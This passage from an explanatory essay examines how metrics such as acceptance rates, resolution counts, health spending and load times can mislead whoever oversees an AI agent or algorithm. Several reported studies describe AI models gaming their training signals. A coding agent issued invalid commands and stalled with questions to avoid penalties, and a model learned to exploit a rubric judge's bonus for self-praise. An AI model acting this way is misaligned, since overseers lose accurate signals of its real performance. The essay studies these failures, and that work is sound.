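The new model had a 28% higher acceptance rate and made 21% fewer suggestions. Multiplying 1.28 by 0.79 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions, if the opportunities to make them stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions. This is useful because bad suggestions are distracting, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much better at writing code.

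In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on a later reaction. After a programmer requested a completion, their system waited until the programmer had finished with that part of the file, then trained the model on the code left there. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of users' code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues call these metrics "un-gamifiable", but Cursor's figures show that a model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less. Dong and colleagues concede that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. People can also keep code because they never found out that it doesn't work, as the maintainers who merged ineffective speed-ups did.

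In March 2026, Cursor reported doing something similar with Composer, a coding agent that makes larger edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also found two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

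Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and won't put up with it. That is plausible for an agent that stops editing code. The argument is less reassuring when the cheating pleases users, as it did the people who tried the GPT-4o update and liked it.

### Paying for silence

Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge for each conversation the agent resolves, which turns a user-reaction metric into a bill. Suppose the online shop hires such an agent, and the contract counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or writes nothing more for 24 hours. A customer asks about a missing refund, the agent replies that it will arrive within five days, and the customer doesn't answer. Any of these could be true:

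- The shop has sent the refund, and it arrives.
- Nobody has issued a refund, and the customer hasn't found out yet.
- The money had already arrived before the agent replied.
- The customer has given up.
- The customer has phoned the shop, which the agent's log doesn't cover.
- The customer has asked the bank to reverse the payment.
- The customer is busy and will write again in two days.

The shop pays in every case. Requiring an explicit thank-you would exclude some of these cases, but a customer who believes a false promise may well say thank you.

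Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 300 end with a confirmation, 400 end in silence and 300 go to a member of staff. At a dollar for each conversation that doesn't go to staff, the shop owes $700. It then phones 100 of the silent customers, chosen at random, and finds that 60 of them had their problem solved, which suggests about 240 of the 400 did. Even if every confirmation was sound, the agent resolved about 540 conversations, at a price of about $1.30 each. The vendor also earns more if the button for reaching a human is hard to find.

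For refunds, the shop can instead check that the payment record shows the money going out and that the customer doesn't raise the same problem again through any channel within two weeks. It could also send some customers to human staff at random for comparison, since people go quiet after talking to humans too. When a customer asks which of two coats is warmer, there is no such record to check.

Other developers also have to decide how to interpret a user doing nothing. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* that a new model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% in the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They count this as a gain in user satisfaction, although a person may also stop searching after believing a wrong answer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that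 records a rejection if the user hasn't accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. Either rule can be reasonable, because a satisfied searcher has nothing more to do, whereas a satisfied programmer has to press a key to accept the suggestion. But the tool also records a rejection when a programmer likes the suggestion and types a variation of it.

### How much of the contrast is left

Measuring thumbs-up ratings and clicks improves very little on asking raters what they prefer. Neither counting more reactions nor asking more raters can correct a false belief that people share. If every customer wrongly believes that a refund is on its way, the resolution rate will be precise but too high.

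Measuring users' reactions still has some advantages over asking paid raters. The users are the people the product is for, and they often have money or work at stake. A randomised test can also show that a change caused their reaction, which a rating of a single output can't. The difference from paid ratings is greater when users react later and would lose something by reacting mistakenly. In a shop, for example, completed purchases reflect what customers expected, while purchases they haven't returned after a month also reflect what they received. The difference is greatest where the shop's owner can check a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, such as a payment in the shop's accounts.

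When people use AI for entertainment or company, there may be no fact to check beyond their reactions. Their enjoyment is then a large part of the result, and the overseer has to choose between the preferences they show in the moment and the ones they report later. On Twitter, these led to different timelines.

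## When a metric can represent what the overseer cares about

Accurate measurements other than clicks can also mislead an overseer. Load times and hospital bills don't depend on anyone's opinion, but an overseer who judges success by them assumes they stand for something else, such as an easy purchase or good care. That assumption can be wrong because the metric measures something different from what the overseer cares about, or because it is measured too early to show the result that matters.

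### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word construct for something they care about but can't observe directly, so they have to infer it from things they can observe. For example, they might infer social status from income, or a teacher's skill from pupils' test scores. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people attribute to unfair computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

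One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly earnings. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within one month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The sum was correct, but it wasn't the person's monthly wage.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, lists several components of construct validity from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The last column applies them to a shop owner who wants checkout to be easy and uses load time to measure that:

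| Component | Question | Load time as a measure of easy checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the metric cover every relevant part of the construct? | No, it leaves out confusing forms and rejected cards |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Compare it with how many attempts customers need to pay |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes, a customer's bad connection |
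| Predictive | Does it predict what should follow from the construct? | Check whether faster loads go with fewer abandoned baskets |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already believe about the construct? | Regular customers should find checkout easier, but their pages may load no faster |

### Health spending in place of health need

A metric can do well on the usual tests and still be badly wrong for some of the people it affects. Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to find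 the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

The algorithm's cost predictions treated Black and White patients about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, discrimination and distrust of doctors contributed to this gap. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, although the algorithm didn't use race as an input.

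The study's best-known result is a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm produced the second figure. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way and changed only what they predicted:

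| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all spending in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, which is why spending had looked like a good stand-in for need. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

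The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers kept the same data and learning method but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Human judgement did little to correct the problem. Doctors reviewed patients with scores in the top 45% and could enrol them, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on factors such as the clinic a patient attended, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.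 But they show that adding a human review after a flawed metric doesn't necessarily correct its errors.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that spending would have passed a conventional validity check because it captures how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use. But spending would have failed if the hospital had named need as the construct and checked Black and White patients separately, which is essentially the comparison that exposed the fault. Besides correlating well with the construct across everyone, a metric has to track it within each group that the decision affects and near the cut-off where the decision changes.

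The same check would help the shop, because a server's timer may match how long customers with new phones wait but miss the several seconds that old phones take to draw the page.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure too. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records suggest. At the same score, Black patients also had less healthy laboratory results and blood pressure, so the finding is unlikely to depend on how the researchers counted conditions. A hospital that wants to do the most good also needs to know which patients will benefit most from extra care, and they may not be the sickest.

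### From code written to software used

An overseer often has a choice of metrics at different distances from the final result. For a coding tool, these include the lines of code written, the versions released and the number of people who use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of them for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

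| Output | Compared with the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. A manager could therefore report that AI had raised output by 180%, by 30% or not at all, depending on whether they counted commits, releases or users.

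Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code. In their model, which they describe as highly stylised, extra code is worth little without extra human work. Releases rose by about 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted the comparable tools from GitHub and OpenAI, though these estimates are imprecise.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, the researchers studied two products without AI. People who adopted them also became more active, but the long-run increase in commits was zero for one product and 23% for the other, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside developers. So a busy period probably explains only part of the AI result.

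The extra code may still have had value. The app stores don't include software that companies write for their own use, and figures on new apps don't measure improvements to old ones. New apps also take time to find an audience.

For the checkout page, rewarding the agent for the number of patches it writes would be the equivalent mistake. The number of patches that reach the live site is better evidence, and load times are better still. But the closer a measure is to the final result, the more it depends on decisions the agent doesn't control. For example, an excellent agent would score badly on live patches if the shop's only reviewer were on holiday.

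### Directing agents at usage or at results

Press reports in 2026 described companies that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the possible effects of such a target. One language model played an employee who supervised a second model as it worked on a task. The researchers told some simulated employees to keep the second model working, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. They then used hidden tests to check whether the work was correct.

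On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that OpenAI audited, the results were:

| Instruction to the simulated employee | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent working | 48.8% | 39.8% | 21,100 |
| Get a correct result cheaply | 48.2% | 25.0% | 9,400 |

The second group solved about the same number of tasks with less than half the tokens, or 51 solved tasks per million tokens compared with the first group's 23. But it did much worse on hard tasks. In one pair of attempts, both agents began with a patch that failed the hidden tests. The employee who had to keep the agent working asked whether the patch would break existing code, and the agent fixed the patch. The other employee said the patch looked good and stopped.

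Neither employee could see the test results, so the one told to pursue results had to guess when the work was correct. Like the engineers who approved the cache, this employee judged the work before seeing the outcome, and pressure to save money made the judgement hastier. An outcome target is much more useful when whoever decides to stop working can check the outcome first.

The study's formal measure of success can also penalize worthwhile spending. It divides the expected number of correct results by the expected cost, so further work improves the score only if it yields more correct results per dollar than the work so far. If an agent has a 48% chance of solving a task after spending one dollar and a 60% chance after spending two, the second dollar lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.30 correct results per dollar. But if a solution is worth $100 to the shop, that dollar adds $12 of expected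 value, so the owner should spend it.

The employees in this study were also language models following detailed instructions about when to continue or stop. When Xu and colleagues stated only the objective, without those instructions, they found no reliable gain in efficiency. The study therefore compares two styles of supervision, and real employees might respond differently to a bonus.

### Using an early sign in place of a later result

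The hidden tests in that simulation produced a result as soon as the work ended, but the overseer often has to wait much longer. A shop owner who cares whether customers come back within six months can't wait that long to assess every patch, so the owner might measure how many customers finish checkout in under a minute. That would be a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a result that arrives too late.

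Medicine has a well-known example of how this can go wrong. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and many doctors in the 1980s prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats in a preliminary phase. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

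The doctors had measured the heartbeats correctly, and extra beats did predict death. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and the harm from those effects outweighed any benefit from a steadier rhythm.

The statistician Ross Prentice had published a condition that rules this out in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let Z be the treatment, S the early measurement and Y the later result. For the shop, Z shows whether a customer got the old page or the new one, S whether the customer checked out quickly, and Y whether the customer returned. Prentice's condition is

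P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The first condition is that once the owner knows whether a customer checked out quickly, knowing which page the customer saw doesn't help predict whether the customer will return. The early measurement also has to predict the later result, or it would be useless. The first condition failed in the heart trial, because among patients with suppressed beats, those taking the drug were more likely to die.

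Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method of forecasting in *The Surrogate Index*. The overseer first uses old data to estimate the chance of the later result for each value of the early measurement:

h(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s).

This estimate is the surrogate index. The overseer then runs a short experiment and compares the average index in the two groups:

predicted effect = average h(S) with the new page − average h(S) with the old page.

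S can include several early measurements. The prediction is right if Prentice's condition holds, the experiment is randomised, and the old relationship between S and Y still applies to the people in the experiment. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate its average effect on employment over nine years.

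### A faster checkout that loses customers

Suppose that in the shop's old data, 80% of fast buyers and 70% of slow buyers return within six months. The agent removes the page on which customers review their order before paying, and the share of fast checkouts rises from 60% to 90%. The predicted return rate goes from

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 76%

to

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 79%.

But without the review page, more customers order the wrong size or send a parcel to an old address. If only 72% of fast buyers now return, while slow buyers return at the same rate as before, the true figure is

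0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 71.8%.

The owner expects a gain of three percentage points and gets a loss of about four. Prentice's condition fails because fast buyers return 80% of the time if they used the old page and 72% if they used the new one. Removing the review page affects the return rate in a way that checkout speed doesn't capture.

The forecast could also have been wrong if removing the page had done no harm. Perhaps fast buyers returned more often because they were regular customers who already knew the form. If so, making a new customer faster wouldn't make that customer more loyal. The 30% of customers who became fast would keep returning at their old rate of 70%, and the overall figure would be

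0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 76%,

which is no gain at all. On this account, about three points of the forecast's error come from mistaking a sign of loyalty for a cause of it, and the other four from the missing review page.

The owner could improve the forecast by adding early measurements that respond to the harm, such as address corrections and refund requests in the first week. But the owner would have to suspect the problem first, as with the guardrail conditions.

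### Finding out whether the agent caused the change

Even if the owner waits six months and measures returns directly, the agent may not have caused any change in them. Prices, the season and competitors' offers also change in that time, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead.

The timing of the request can also create a false improvement. Suppose 88% of page loads meet the two-second target in an average week, and the figure varies randomly from week to week. The owner calls in the agent after an unusually bad week, when only 84% met the target. Even if the agent does nothing, the next week's figure will be 88% on average, so the agent will appear to have raised it by four percentage points.

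An A/B test solves both problems, because the season and the ordinary recovery affect both groups. But it measures the combined effect of everything the agent changed, so it can't show which of ten edits helped. Identifying which decisions helped is harder for a system that makes thousands of small ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty at Pinterest, a site where people save and browse images. Return visits are sparse and delayed, and the company can only partly attribute them to any one earlier recommendation.

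A control group also works only if the new page doesn't affect people who don't see it. The shop's cache does affect them, because it takes up memory on a server that handles both pages. The A/B test may then show no difference between the groups even though the change has slowed the shop for everyone.

A test can also overstate the effect of a change. Suppose the shop has 100 coats left, and customers with the faster page buy 60 before the coats run out, leaving 40 for the control group. The test shows 50% higher sales with the faster page. But if the owner gives everyone the faster page, the shop still sells 100 coats.

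The owner could instead switch the whole shop between the two pages on randomly chosen days. That would solve the problem of the shared server, as long as one day's load doesn't affect the next, but four weeks would provide only 28 days to compare instead of 40,000 separate page loads. The coats would still be a problem, because those sold on one day aren't available the next.

### Worse search results, more searches

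An experiment can correctly measure an effect that the overseer would misread. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. That group made over 10% more searches per user than the control group and brought in over 30% more revenue per user. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and advertisements looked more useful next to bad results.

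Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all web searches, so more searches per user might have seemed like progress. The researchers explained the mistake by splitting the total into parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

A session is one period of searching. More sessions per user suggest that users are choosing to come back, but more searches per session often mean that they are struggling. Suppose a typical user has 20 sessions a month with two searches in each, for a total of 40 searches. If the bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total rises to 44. If frustrated users later cut back to 17 sessions, the total falls to about 37, but a two-week experiment might measure only the increase.

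The researchers therefore recommended sessions per user as the main measure of success. That metric is closer to what Microsoft wanted from Bing, though return visits are only a rough sign of whether users are better off. The metric also changes slowly, so the company still needed faster signals.

### Choosing early metrics from past experiments

Many companies look for such signals by comparing users. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest studied people who had recently been active on at most one day a week and looked for behaviour that came before two weeks with at least three active days each. About 4% of these people made that change. The researchers' model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which means that it ranked a random person who made the change above a random person who didn't 65–70% of the time.

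Some of the apparent signals depended on how the researchers adjusted for ordinary activity. Clicks, for example, correlated positively with later activity when the researchers compared a person's count with that person's own past counts, but negatively when they compared clicks per item viewed. Saving images and exploring related ones correlated positively with later activity under both methods.

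Wang and colleagues also found that people returned a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. This is only a correlation between users, like the link between heart reactions and return visits at Meta, so the company used the analysis only to choose candidates, which it then tested in live experiments. It reports that engagement and measures related to retention improved.

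Past A/B tests provide more direct evidence than comparisons between customers, which show only that fast buyers are more loyal. Each test shows how one change the shop made affected both the early metric and the later result. If the changes that increased fast checkouts also tended to bring more customers back, the owner has some reason to trust fast checkouts when judging a similar change.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) develop this approach in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, using tests from a large recommendation system. They find that the best early metric depends on the size of the new test. The later result is usually noisy, so researchers need a less noisy substitute in a small test but can rely more on the later result in a very large one.

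Chance can make an early metric look better than it is, because both measurements in a test usually come from the same people. If one group happens to include more keen customers, it will have more fast checkouts and more return visits, even if the change did nothing. Across many small tests, these chance differences look like a real relationship between the two measurements. The owner can reduce this error by randomly splitting the customers in each old test, then measuring fast checkouts in one half and return visits in the other.

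In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 14 days of data to predict effects at 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the later measurements about 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but high agreement is easy to reach when most tests show no clear effect. The early and late data also measured the same quantity, so the task was easier than predicting returns from checkout speed.

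Past experiments are also a guide only to changes like those already tried. The shop's earlier tests may all have made checkout faster by compressing images or removing unused code, and they may correctly show that such changes bring customers back. Those tests don't cover an agent that removes the order-review page, and training the agent to produce fast checkouts would make such unusual changes more likely. The owner can still use the early metric to decide quickly, but should keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the old page for the full six months and compare the share of customers who return in each group.

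## What happens when a system is trained on the metric

A shop's past tests may show that customers return more often when checkout is fast. If the shop then trains an agent on checkout speed, that link can break. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal when a system is optimized for the measure.

### Four ways to lose the link

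Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can produce this result. The last column applies them to the shop:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example at the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest reading also selects for lucky errors | The patch with the best load times happened to run in a quiet week |
| Extremal | The search reaches options unlike those in the old data, where the relationship breaks down | Simpler pages used to sell more, so the agent keeps removing things until customers can't choose a delivery date |
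| Causal | The metric and the goal moved together for a reason that the change doesn't affect | The shop's fast pages have few payment errors because one careful engineer wrote them, so speeding up another page doesn't fix its payments |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals responds to the metric | The shop picks the delivery company that quotes prices fastest, so one company sends a rough price at once and bills a higher one later |

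Timing each patch for longer reduces the effect of a lucky week but doesn't help with the other three problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to correct, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high reading. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the metric and the goal may look sound until the search is strong enough to go beyond the familiar range.

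### Picking the best of 1,000 patches

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and the owner keeps the one with the highest reading on a metric M, where

M = G + E.

G is the patch's true value to the owner and E is an independent measurement error. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so an average patch has a true value of 0.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning reading averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that reading on average:

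expected true value = 4.58 / 2 = 2.29.

A perfect metric would have picked a patch with an expected true value of 3.24, so the owner loses nearly a third of the possible gain. They will also be disappointed if they treat the metric's reading as the true value. But the chosen patch is still far better than average, and a longer search helps. The patch with the highest reading out of a million would have an expected true value of 3.44.

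### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows, so very large errors are much more common.

Suppose that one patch in 1,000 breaks the timer, whatever the patch's true value. The false readings are higher than any honest one and vary so widely that the largest error decides which broken patch wins. The expected true value of the winner is then:

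| Patches tried | Normal errors only | Chance that at least one patch breaks the timer | With broken timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

Trying more patches helps at first, but eventually makes it almost certain that the owner picks an average patch with a broken timer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A very high reading can come from an excellent patch with a modest timing error in its favor, or from an ordinary patch with a huge one. If the errors are normally distributed, very good patches and very large errors are both rare, so a high reading usually reflects both a good patch and some error. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, a very high reading is far more likely to come from one enormous error, which is unrelated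 to the patch's quality. As the owner demands higher readings, the expected true value of the patches that qualify falls back to the average. The proof assumes that error and value are independent and that the error has a much heavier tail than the value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are even negatively correlated among the metric's highest readings.

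### What the metric leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate timer measures only part of what the owner wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot gains as long as it can move resources from those attributes to the ones in its objective.

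Suppose the shop has 100 hours of engineering time a month and spends x hours on speed and the rest on safe payments. Each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before, so the total value is

√x + √(100 − x).

With 10 hours on speed, the total is 12.6. An agent that counts only speed will keep moving hours to it. The total rises to 14.1 at 50 hours, then falls to 12.6 at 90 and 10 at 100.

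The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can become arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Loosely, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when returns diminish. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can get bad enough. Leaked card details fit the second condition much better than an untidy page does.

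The model only partly fits the checkout page. If the page makes the same request twice, removing one copy speeds it up without making payments less safe. The agent has to sacrifice something else only after it has removed such waste, so its early patches are less worrying than its later ones. An agent that can't edit the fraud check also can't sacrifice it for speed. In the model, the agent also never stops optimising, but the owner might be satisfied with two seconds.

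An objective could include everything people care about but simplify it too much, an objection from Neth that *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites. The paper also shows how small an error can lead a strong optimiser to disaster. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The agent rates three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. It agrees with people on 75% of the settings, but if it optimises fully, it chooses the crash. This worst case shows that a disastrous objective can pass a test of average agreement, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

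Economists have found a similar problem with employees. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a firm might pay fixed wages even when it has good, objective measures of output. If the firm pays well for the tasks it can measure, employees move their effort away from the others. MIT Sloan's report on a talk by Holmstrom gives the example of teachers whose salaries depend on test scores. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) says firms typically do best to avoid strong financial incentives, and he blames powerful but misaligned ones for the scandal at Wells Fargo bank.

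That result assumes that tasks compete for an employee's effort and that the employee would do some of the unmeasured work anyway. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and with more computing time it may do both tasks. But training on one task can still weaken behaviour the model already had. Suppose the agent normally asks customers to confirm their address, which takes half a second. A strong reward for speed is more likely than a weak one to remove that step. Meta's experiment with heart reactions fits this pattern, since putting more weight on hearts made the chatbot's helpfulness score fall further.

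### Preference scores under the same pressure

Training on human preferences instead doesn't avoid Goodhart's law, because a reward model's score is also a proxy for what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic demonstration. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the gold model's score peaked and then fell.

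For picking the best of n answers, they fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where the gold score starts at zero and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero when d = α/β. Since the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Searching a hundred times as many answers therefore only doubles d, which is one reason why modest searches can look safe.

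Later papers, including those by Kwa and colleagues and Cross and colleagues, still cite this work. But the 2022 paper advised caution about extrapolating from its curves, because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model strategically and the curves might not hold for models that were.

It is less clear why the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, meaning extreme values were very rare. If the errors were also independent of quality, optimisation shouldn't have reduced quality. They suggest that the errors depend on quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

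Kwa and colleagues also give an example where dependence between error and quality causes trouble, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. Very high readings then come almost entirely from ordinary options with lucky errors. They say that the expected quality falls to zero in the limit, but under their assumptions it approaches 1, because the best of the noisy options need the least luck. Expected quality never exceeds 1, however hard the owner selects.

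Developers also train models against language-model judges that follow a written list of criteria, or rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge a known weakness by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and health tasks. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

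The table shows results on separate tests of the same two skills for the original model and for models trained with and without the self-praise bonus:

| Model | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The model took much longer to exploit some features than others. On the health tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for blessings after about 68 training steps but the one for self-praise only after about 460. A developer who stopped after 300 steps would miss the self-praise problem and might conclude that the judge is sound. The model tended to exploit features sooner if they were more common in good answers early in training, probably because it learned them along with the task.

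The experiment can't show how often ordinary rubrics fail, because Wang and colleagues chose the bias and made it large. The score without the bonus also came from a language model, so it may have been flawed too.

A model judge can also be unreliable when nobody is training against it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge the same 1,520 responses with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In the largest shift, one judge marked 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without the sentence, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the rated model's release to millions of users. Its written reasoning never mentioned those consequences. Describing the consequences wouldn't change the reading on a server's timer.

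### Which kind of criterion fails sooner?

Measured outcomes and preference judgments tend to fail in different ways. If the timer works, a faster reading means the page really is faster, and the danger is in everything the timer doesn't record. A preference judge can object to a missing fraud check that nobody listed, but may also reward a patch that sounds convincing and does nothing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many reward models work less well on questions or answer formats unlike those in their training data. Training a system against such a reward model may well steer it towards those unfamiliar cases.

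Automatic checks of the answer avoid that problem, but need a known answer or a precise specification. The survey also warns that reward models that score each step of an answer can lead to severe reward hacking, where the system raises its score without doing better work. These models give feedback more often than a check at the end, but each score is noisier.

To compare the two criteria fairly, researchers would have to optimise equally hard for both. They could start from the same agent, pick the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 patches, once by load time and once by engineers' preferences, and then judge the winners by a measure used in neither selection, such as profit after refunds. None of the studies discussed here does this. Wen and colleagues came closest by training on correctness and on approval, but they didn't match the amount of optimisation.

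If the owner's true value and both criteria are jointly normal, the criterion more correlated with true value selects better patches on average, however many the owner tries. With heavy-tailed or dependent errors, the ranking can reverse as the owner tries more patches, so a comparison on ordinary patches doesn't show which criterion is safer to train on.

### Changing the criterion

One way an overseer can make the criterion itself safer is to set a threshold instead of asking for the maximum. Once the page meets the threshold by loading in 1.9 seconds, the agent gains nothing by removing the fraud check to save another tenth of a second.

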